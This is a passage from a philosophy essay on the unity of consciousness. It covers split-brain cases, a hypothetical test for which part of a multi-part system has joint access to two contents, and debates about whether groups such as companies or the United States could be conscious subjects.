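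Her argument is a good reason to examine mechanisms and not just collect more reports. The causal links between parts of a system are objective, and experiments can reveal them. But the argument doesn't establish which objective facts unify experiences, so it leaves open whether the links needed for joint access unify them.

One reply is that there is nothing more to find. On this view, some unity is part of the content of perception, as when we see a colour and a shape as belonging to one object, or several objects in one space. All other unity is a matter of access, which means that different contents are ready for use at the same point in the same system. Someone who looks at a wall while remembering a tune has two experiences and can use both, but has no additional feeling of their being together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar observation by the philosopher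 Christopher Hill, who says that however hard he tries, he can't find an experience that includes all his others.

Sperling's observers are a problem for this view because they seemed to experience the whole array but couldn't report two full rows. Its defenders can answer that someone may have two abilities without being able to use them at the same time, as a musician may be able to play both the piano and the violin but not at once. Both rows could likewise be available for report even if reporting one prevents the observer from reporting the other. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a weaker notion of access unity than Bayne and Chalmers's, which requires the conjunction itself to be available.

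Bayne and Chalmers think this leaves out the single experience that includes the others. They find it hard or impossible to imagine one subject having two experiences at once without also having them together. They take this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe it can't happen.

On their view, access can break down while experience stays unified. A split-brain patient might experience both words in a single field of consciousness but be unable to use them together. He would then be wrong about his own experience, since each hemisphere would indicate that there was only one word. So the requirements for joint access aren't necessary for phenomenal unity. They aren't sufficient either, because we can conceive of a being that meets them all but has no experiences.

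To infer phenomenal unity from joint access, both sides would need to add the premise that the joint holder experiences both contents at the same time. Phenomenal unity would then follow from Bayne and Chalmers's thesis that all of a subject's simultaneous experiences are unified. On the view that unity is only access and perceptual content, joint access is enough without the added premise.

Whether an AI system could satisfy that premise depends on the theory of consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of information is simply having it enter the brain's global workspace, and that the same could in principle happen in a machine. They still advise caution about Claude, partly because it has no body and no lasting memory of events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the access they found involves experience.

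### A test plan for an unknown system

Suppose a company offers a service that takes a photograph and a sound recording and returns one written answer. One part processes photographs and another processes recordings. The company lets a tester question the parts separately and edit what they store. On each trial, the photograph shows which of four people has a key, which has a torch, which has a parcel and which has a map. The recording indicates which of four rooms each person is in.

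The service could work in at least three ways:

- **No joint holder.** Each part makes a list, and a script prints the lists together.
- **One member.** The photograph part sends its list to the recording part, which writes the answer.
- **Only the whole.** The parts exchange partial results that let the connected service use both lists flexibly, but neither part ever has both.

The tester prepares questions that the company hasn't seen, such as "The kitchen is flooding. Which object is in danger?" and "Which room should a courier visit to collect the key?" She also gives a correction and asks for an updated answer: "Carla and Dev were actually in each other's rooms. Where is the torch now?" If she assigns the objects and rooms at random, each question has four equally likely answers, and someone with only one of the lists will be right 25% of the time.

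She then works through these steps.

1. She gives each part both lists in writing and checks that it can answer questions of this kind. This does the same job as showing "fire" and "arm" to one hemisphere.
2. On fresh trials, she asks the connected service to state both lists.
3. She asks the connected service new questions that depend on both.
4. She disconnects the parts and asks each of them further questions about the same trial. This comes after the previous step because a part might become a joint holder while it helps to answer.
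5. On another trial, once the parts have exchanged information, she changes who has the key in the photograph part's memory, reconnects the parts and asks about the key again.

If an individual that has both lists answers correctly 90% of the time, the three possibilities predict roughly these results:

| Test | No joint holder | Recording part is the joint holder | Only the whole is the joint holder |
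|---|---|---|---|
| Service states both lists | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Connected service answers new questions | 25% | 90% | 90% |
| Photograph part answers alone | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Recording part answers alone | 25% | 90% | 25% |
| Tester changes the photograph part's memory | Printed list changes, but new questions stay at chance | Answers stay the same | Answers about the key change |

Ten questions per test can be enough for a clear result. Assuming the questions are independent, the recording part is about 13,500 times more likely to get nine right on its own if it has both lists than if it is guessing. It is about 29,000 times more likely to get only three right if it is guessing than if it has both lists.

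Suppose the recording part does pass. The tester can then ask both parts about a detail that is on neither list, such as the colour of Carla's coat. If only the photograph part can answer correctly, the recording part still has joint access to the objects and rooms, but it can't access other information in the service.

A result in the last column would need more checking. For example, the script in the first design might contain a rule for finding objects, and the tester's questions might have been too similar to expose the rule's limits. She could ask for longer plans or introduce a new kind of object partway through. If the connected service still succeeds and both parts still fail alone, the whole service is the best candidate for the joint holder.

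The plan works only if the parts can answer questions by themselves. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model can't, so its failure in isolation would be no evidence about who has joint access. The smallest unit that could take the test would be the running model, so the tester would have to treat that as the member.

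## Whether the committee itself could be the one subject

One possible result of testing the photograph and recording service was that the connected service could use both lists flexibly although neither part could. People who raise the committee objection tend to overlook this possibility. If Ann and Ben are both subjects, it seems natural to assume that the pair is not a third subject.

Whether the pair counts as one subject depends on what "subject" means. A group might be an agent with aims it acts on, it might have joint access to two contents, or there might be something it is like to be the group. The case for group agency is much stronger than the case for group experience, and some philosophers accept group agency but reject group experience.

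### What makes a group an agent

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) uses a definition he shares with Pettit, on which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. A company with an official view of its market, a profit target and staff who carry out its decisions fits this definition, but the shoppers who happen to be in a supermarket don't. Two people carrying a piano downstairs don't form a group agent either, because their individual intentions are enough to explain what they do.

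List's argument that group agents really exist has two premises.

1. Our best theories of some social phenomena, such as the theory of the firm in economics, describe groups as agents with beliefs and desires.
2. We should accept that the things our best theories describe exist, unless we find a reason not to.

Conclusion: we should accept, at least provisionally, that some groups are agents.

List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a statement about a company's beliefs is not always shorthand for a statement about what its members believe on the same question. Because of the discursive dilemma, a consistent group's judgement on one proposition generally has to depend on its members' views on other propositions too. This strengthens the case for treating the committee itself as a subject.

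The three workers who voted on a pay sacrifice illustrate this. All three opposed it, but a majority accepted each premise in its favor, so their company approved it. If all three had instead believed that there was no serious danger, they would still have opposed the sacrifice unanimously, but the company would have rejected it. The company's decision differs between the two cases even though the workers' opinions of the sacrifice are the same.

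But agency requires much less than joint access. List allows that even a thermostat might count as a very basic agent, though he sees little to gain from describing it that way.

### Access for the group and for its members

List also holds that groups can literally have what he calls awareness, which includes explicit beliefs that the group can access and report. For example, we can ask what the FBI is aware of in an investigation. His university has something like sleep, since it suspends business during vacations and responds only to emergencies. None of this requires the group to have experiences.

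If List is right, a committee doesn't necessarily lack joint access. But a group's access often depends on a member who also has it, such as a secretary who reads the results of the workers' three votes and orders the guard.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, Schwitzgebel (2014) gives a clearer example of access that only the whole has. He imagines aliens called antheads, which look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects where we have neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system. Antheads attend our schools, hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare, although none of the insects knows who Shakespeare was.

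An anthead that saw a red square could name it, sort it and reconsider if told that the pack had no red squares, though none of its insects could. The example is fictional, but anyone who thinks that neurons give us joint access by interacting has little reason to deny that insects could do the same for an anthead. So the assumption that subjects can't make up a further subject is wrong for access.

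### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel's own conclusion is about experience. His argument assumes materialism, which holds that we are conscious because our matter is organised in the right way, not because of an immaterial spirit.

1. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies were very different.
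2. Such aliens could have bodies in several separate pieces, or consist of smaller animals as antheads do. So a group of separate organisms can be conscious.
3. If intelligent groups can be conscious, so can groups that are only about as intelligent as rabbits.
4. The United States, considered as one thing with people among its parts, processes information, pursues goals and monitors itself at least as well as a rabbit does.

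Conclusion: if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, with a stream of experience in addition to those of its citizens.

Schwitzgebel supports the fourth premise by comparing the number of connections within a brain with the number between people in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, whose eyes each contain about 10⁸ light receptors, making 3 × 10¹⁶. People mostly look at things other people have made or arranged. If 1/300 of this visual stimulation counts as information passing between people, the total is again 10¹⁴.

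That is a generous way to count connections, and Schwitzgebel agrees that quantity isn't enough, since a huge download wouldn't be conscious. He puts more weight on how the United States uses information. Its army moves around mountains, its census counts its population, and its State Department announces its positions.

Chalmers suggested an objection to Schwitzgebel without endorsing it. The objection is that the country's abilities may come mainly from those of individual people, and only slightly from the relations between them. An anthead steered by two intelligent little people talking to each other inside its hump might behave cleverly, but we would hesitate to say that it had experiences besides theirs.

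Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system may likewise detect a snake largely by itself and pass on the result. He adds that 300 million people exchange far more information than two do. This may save the argument about the United States, but it doesn't help the case for a small committee, because three workers around a table are much more like the two people in the hump than like ten million insects.

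### How much the members depend on one another

List accepts that groups are agents but doubts that they have experiences. He relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed. According to the theory, a physical system is more conscious the more it integrates information, and a quantity called Φ (phi) measures that integration.

To calculate a simple version of Φ, we divide the system's components into two sets, A and B. We fix the present state of A, set B at random, and measure in bits how uncertain A's next state is. This is EI(B→A). We then do the reverse and add the results:

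EI(B→A) + EI(A→B).

Φ is this sum for the division of the system that makes it smallest, after an adjustment for the sizes of the two sets.

Suppose Ann and Ben each hold up a red or green card in every round. If each repeats their own last card, neither person's card affects the other's next card, so Φ is 0. If each copies the other's last card, randomising either person's card creates one bit of uncertainty about the other's next card, so Φ is 2.

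List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in real groups:

- Large organisations consist of units that depend more on what happens inside them than on each other.
- In a central body such as a board of directors, the other members would carry on in a fairly orderly way if some of them began to act at random.
- Most of the information processing takes place inside individual people, and the connections between them add only a moderate amount.

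The reason about the board is the weakest, because orderly behaviour can still depend heavily on other people. A director who faithfully follows a colleague's random memos is orderly, but his next action is as unpredictable as the memos.

List's argument needs only the claim that a high Φ is necessary for a high level of consciousness. It therefore isn't refuted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example of a system that does mechanical calculations and has a very high Φ but doesn't seem conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate enough information. List allows this for groups in science fiction. The remaining disagreement is largely about how far real groups fall short, which is hard to settle because calculating Φ requires a complete diagram of how the components affect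 one another.

### Principles against conscious wholes with conscious parts

List's argument allows that a group could be conscious if its members were connected closely enough. Other philosophers and scientists have proposed principles that would rule out some or all such groups, however close the connections.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s that no organism that can feel pain is made up of parts that can each feel pain on their own. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees might feel pain as a single subject, and Schwitzgebel finds no other argument for the rule. Block's counterexample is a person whose brain absorbs tiny conscious organisms, each of which chooses to do the job of one neuron. The person would behave as before and still report having experiences, but Putnam's rule implies that the person would no longer feel pain.

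Tononi's exclusion postulate says that when one integrated system contains another, only the one that integrates the most information (has the highest Φ) is conscious. He appeals to Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things exist than we need to, and argues that it seems absurd for a conversation between two people to create a further mind. List points out that the postulate would rule out group consciousness even if a group's Φ were substantial, as long as each member's was higher.

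Schwitzgebel's counterexample is an election with so many ballot measures, organised in the right way, that the electorate integrates more information than any voter's brain. One more postal vote could then make every voter unconscious without changing how any of them behaves. A defender could accept this and add that no real election integrates nearly that much information. But the example also shows that the postulate only partly supports the committee objection, because it implies that the members and the whole can't both be conscious, but not that the members are always the conscious ones.

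Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a narrower principle. Suppose a whole has an organisation that would normally be enough for a particular conscious state. On his principle, it lacks that state if at least one part plays a role in the organisation that meets two conditions:

- **A.** To play the role, the part must have conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what it is, does or should do.
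- **B.** If no part played a role of this kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the conscious state.

Antheads can be conscious on this principle, because their insects have no thoughts about the anthead. The person in Block's example can be conscious too, because ordinary neurons could do the organisms' job. The United States cannot, because it would not behave as it does if its citizens did not think about it. Kammerer's reason for the principle is that we should not ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behaviour, which is also why we don't ascribe it to puppets.

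Kammerer's principle applies to one conscious state at a time. He imagines that the organisms in someone's brain deliberately make that person talk about a theorem too difficult for any human to understand. The person would stay conscious but would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. Similarly, a committee could have some experiences without experiencing the contents of a joint answer that its members composed on its behalf.

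In *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel (2016) replies with the example of Leo, who processes video of part of the Tonga Trench for a conscious group. On Monday he doesn't know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out but works as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and carries on only because he thinks the group would otherwise lose sight of the trench. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs that reason to carry on.

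Leo processes the video the same way all week, but on Wednesday he needs a conscious thought about the group to keep going. The principle seems to imply that the group's visual experience disappears for a day. Kammerer could answer that the role never requires the thought, since Leo managed without it on Monday. But Schwitzgebel argues that if we read "requires" too strictly, condition A will be almost impossible to meet, because Kammerer allows that something without consciousness can play a complex role.

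Schwitzgebel also questions the reason for the principle. An army may land somewhere because that place offers the clearest route to the capital, and this explanation is much simpler than a list of every soldier's motives. And if an explanation in terms of parts always made the whole's mind unnecessary, an explanation in terms of cells might make our own minds unnecessary too. Kammerer's principle handles Block's example better than Putnam's does, but it still needs a workable account of when a role requires a thought.

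### Unity between the experiences of different people

Bayne and Chalmers hold that all of a subject's simultaneous experiences are unified. Roelofs (2016), in *The unity of consciousness, within subjects and between subjects*, asks whether, conversely, unified experiences must all belong to one subject. Suppose Ann's experience of red is unified with Ben's experience of a square. There is an argument that this is impossible.

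1. If two experiences are unified, a larger experience includes both.
2. Every experience has a subject, so someone has the larger experience and therefore has both of the smaller ones.
3. An experience can belong to only one subject.

Conclusion: that someone is both Ann and Ben, so they are not two subjects after all.

Roelofs accepts the first two premises but rejects the third for subjects that overlap. When the roof of a car is scratched, the car is scratched too, but there is only one scratch. In the same way, a single experience of red could belong both to Ann and to a larger subject that includes her. Ann would not experience the square, but the larger subject would experience both the red and the square. Roelofs suggests that if radio transmitters in two people's brains unified some of their experiences, the pair or some larger group would have to be a conscious subject.

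Roelofs uses a coffee cup to explain how this might feel to Ann. We see only the front of the cup, but we are aware of it as having a back. Ann might similarly be aware of her experience of red as one side of something with another side hidden from her. Knowing someone very well would not be enough, because a person who constantly imagines how an old teacher would see things might go on doing so after the teacher has died.

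If Roelofs is right, thoughts divided among different beings can sometimes make up a whole, contrary to a premise of the "Achilles" argument that Kant criticised. If a pair with unified experiences answered "red square", a tester could correctly conclude that one subject had experienced both the colour and the shape. She would be wrong only if she thought there were no other subjects. But Roelofs defends the possibility of such unity without specifying which physical connections would produce it, and Ann and Ben's printed form gives us no reason to think their experiences are unified.

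### When the number of subjects is not exact

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole*, argue that the number of subjects need not be a definite whole number. By a subject they mean a bundle of unified experiences that is as large as possible. They discuss an example from Roelofs in which two conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until there is a single subject. There are four possibilities:

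- the number of subjects is the same throughout
- there are never any subjects
- the number changes suddenly when one particular connection is made
- the number changes gradually.

Only quite radical views accept either of the first two options. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reject a sudden change because a single connection makes so little difference to how the brains work. If the change is gradual, at some stage there must be neither exactly one subject nor exactly two.

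Integrated information theory implies sudden changes, so the argument won't persuade the theory's supporters. But anyone who denies intermediate cases has to hold that every possible way of joining two brains involves a sudden change, which is a much stronger claim than saying that some do. The argument doesn't make every case unclear, just as borderline cases of baldness don't mean that nobody is definitely bald.

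Schwitzgebel and Nelson also imagine two alien brains that share some tissue. In Tiny Overlap, each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a motor. In Massive Overlap, they share a million experiences, but one also sees a green dot and the other a red dot. It seems natural to count two subjects in Tiny Overlap and one slightly disunified subject in Massive Overlap, but neither number seems right for cases in between.

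Suppose a tester could check any two of these experiences for unity. In Tiny Overlap, about half the pairs would be unified. In Massive Overlap, all but one of roughly 500 billion pairs would be. If she happened to check only the green and red dots, she might wrongly conclude that the aliens were almost entirely separate. She would learn much more from the share of pairs that are unified than from a count of subjects.

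Some people object that they can't imagine experiences being only partly unified. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that we should expect this, because we would be trying to imagine them in a single unified experience.

They apply the idea to a future AI system made up of a large computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, each with its own processor. If the parts are conscious and closely connected, there may be one subject with 200 bodies. If they have few connections, there may be 200 subjects, or 201 if the orbiting computer is also conscious. Many designs lie in between, and calling one of them "101 subjects" would make it sound too much like 101 separate people. Schwitzgebel doubts that conscious AI systems, if possible, would generally be as unified as people seem to be.

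Even if nobody can say how many subjects the system contains, it could still definitely have or lack joint access to a particular pair of contents. For example, if one robot sees a red card and another hears a high tone, an engineer can test whether the orbiting computer can use both in planning.

### The views applied to the workers' company

The table shows how these views apply to the company that approved the pay sacrifice, assuming that the company keeps its decisions consistent and that its three owners communicate only in ordinary ways. The last column concerns the objection's claim that no single subject has the conjunction.

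| View | What it implies about the company | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| List and Pettit on agency | The company is an agent with its own judgement | It fails if the company can also use that judgement flexibly, but only for access |
| Schwitzgebel on the United States | Three people are probably too few for group experience | It stands here, but in a conscious nation it would show only that there are extra subjects |
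| List on integration | The company has awareness but little or no experience | It stands for experience but not for access |
| Putnam's rule | The workers can feel pain, so the company can't | It stands for pain |
| Exclusion postulate | The company has no experience if each worker's brain integrates more information | It stands for experience |
| Kammerer's principle | The company doesn't experience its decision, which depends on the workers' thoughts about the company | It stands for experience of this decision |
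| Roelofs on unity | The company has both contents in one experience only if its workers' experiences are unified | It stands here, but with unity it would show only that there are extra subjects |
| Schwitzgebel and Nelson on counting | There are three subjects | It stands here, but its question has no exact answer in borderline cases |

Linking the workers' brains with transmitters would change some of these results. On List's view, the company might become more conscious as the workers came to depend more on each other. Under the exclusion postulate, the company would be conscious only if it integrated more information than any worker's brain, and the workers would then lose consciousness. The company still couldn't feel pain under Putnam's rule. On Kammerer's principle, the company might gain new experiences, but it still wouldn't experience any decision that depended on the workers'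 thoughts about the company.
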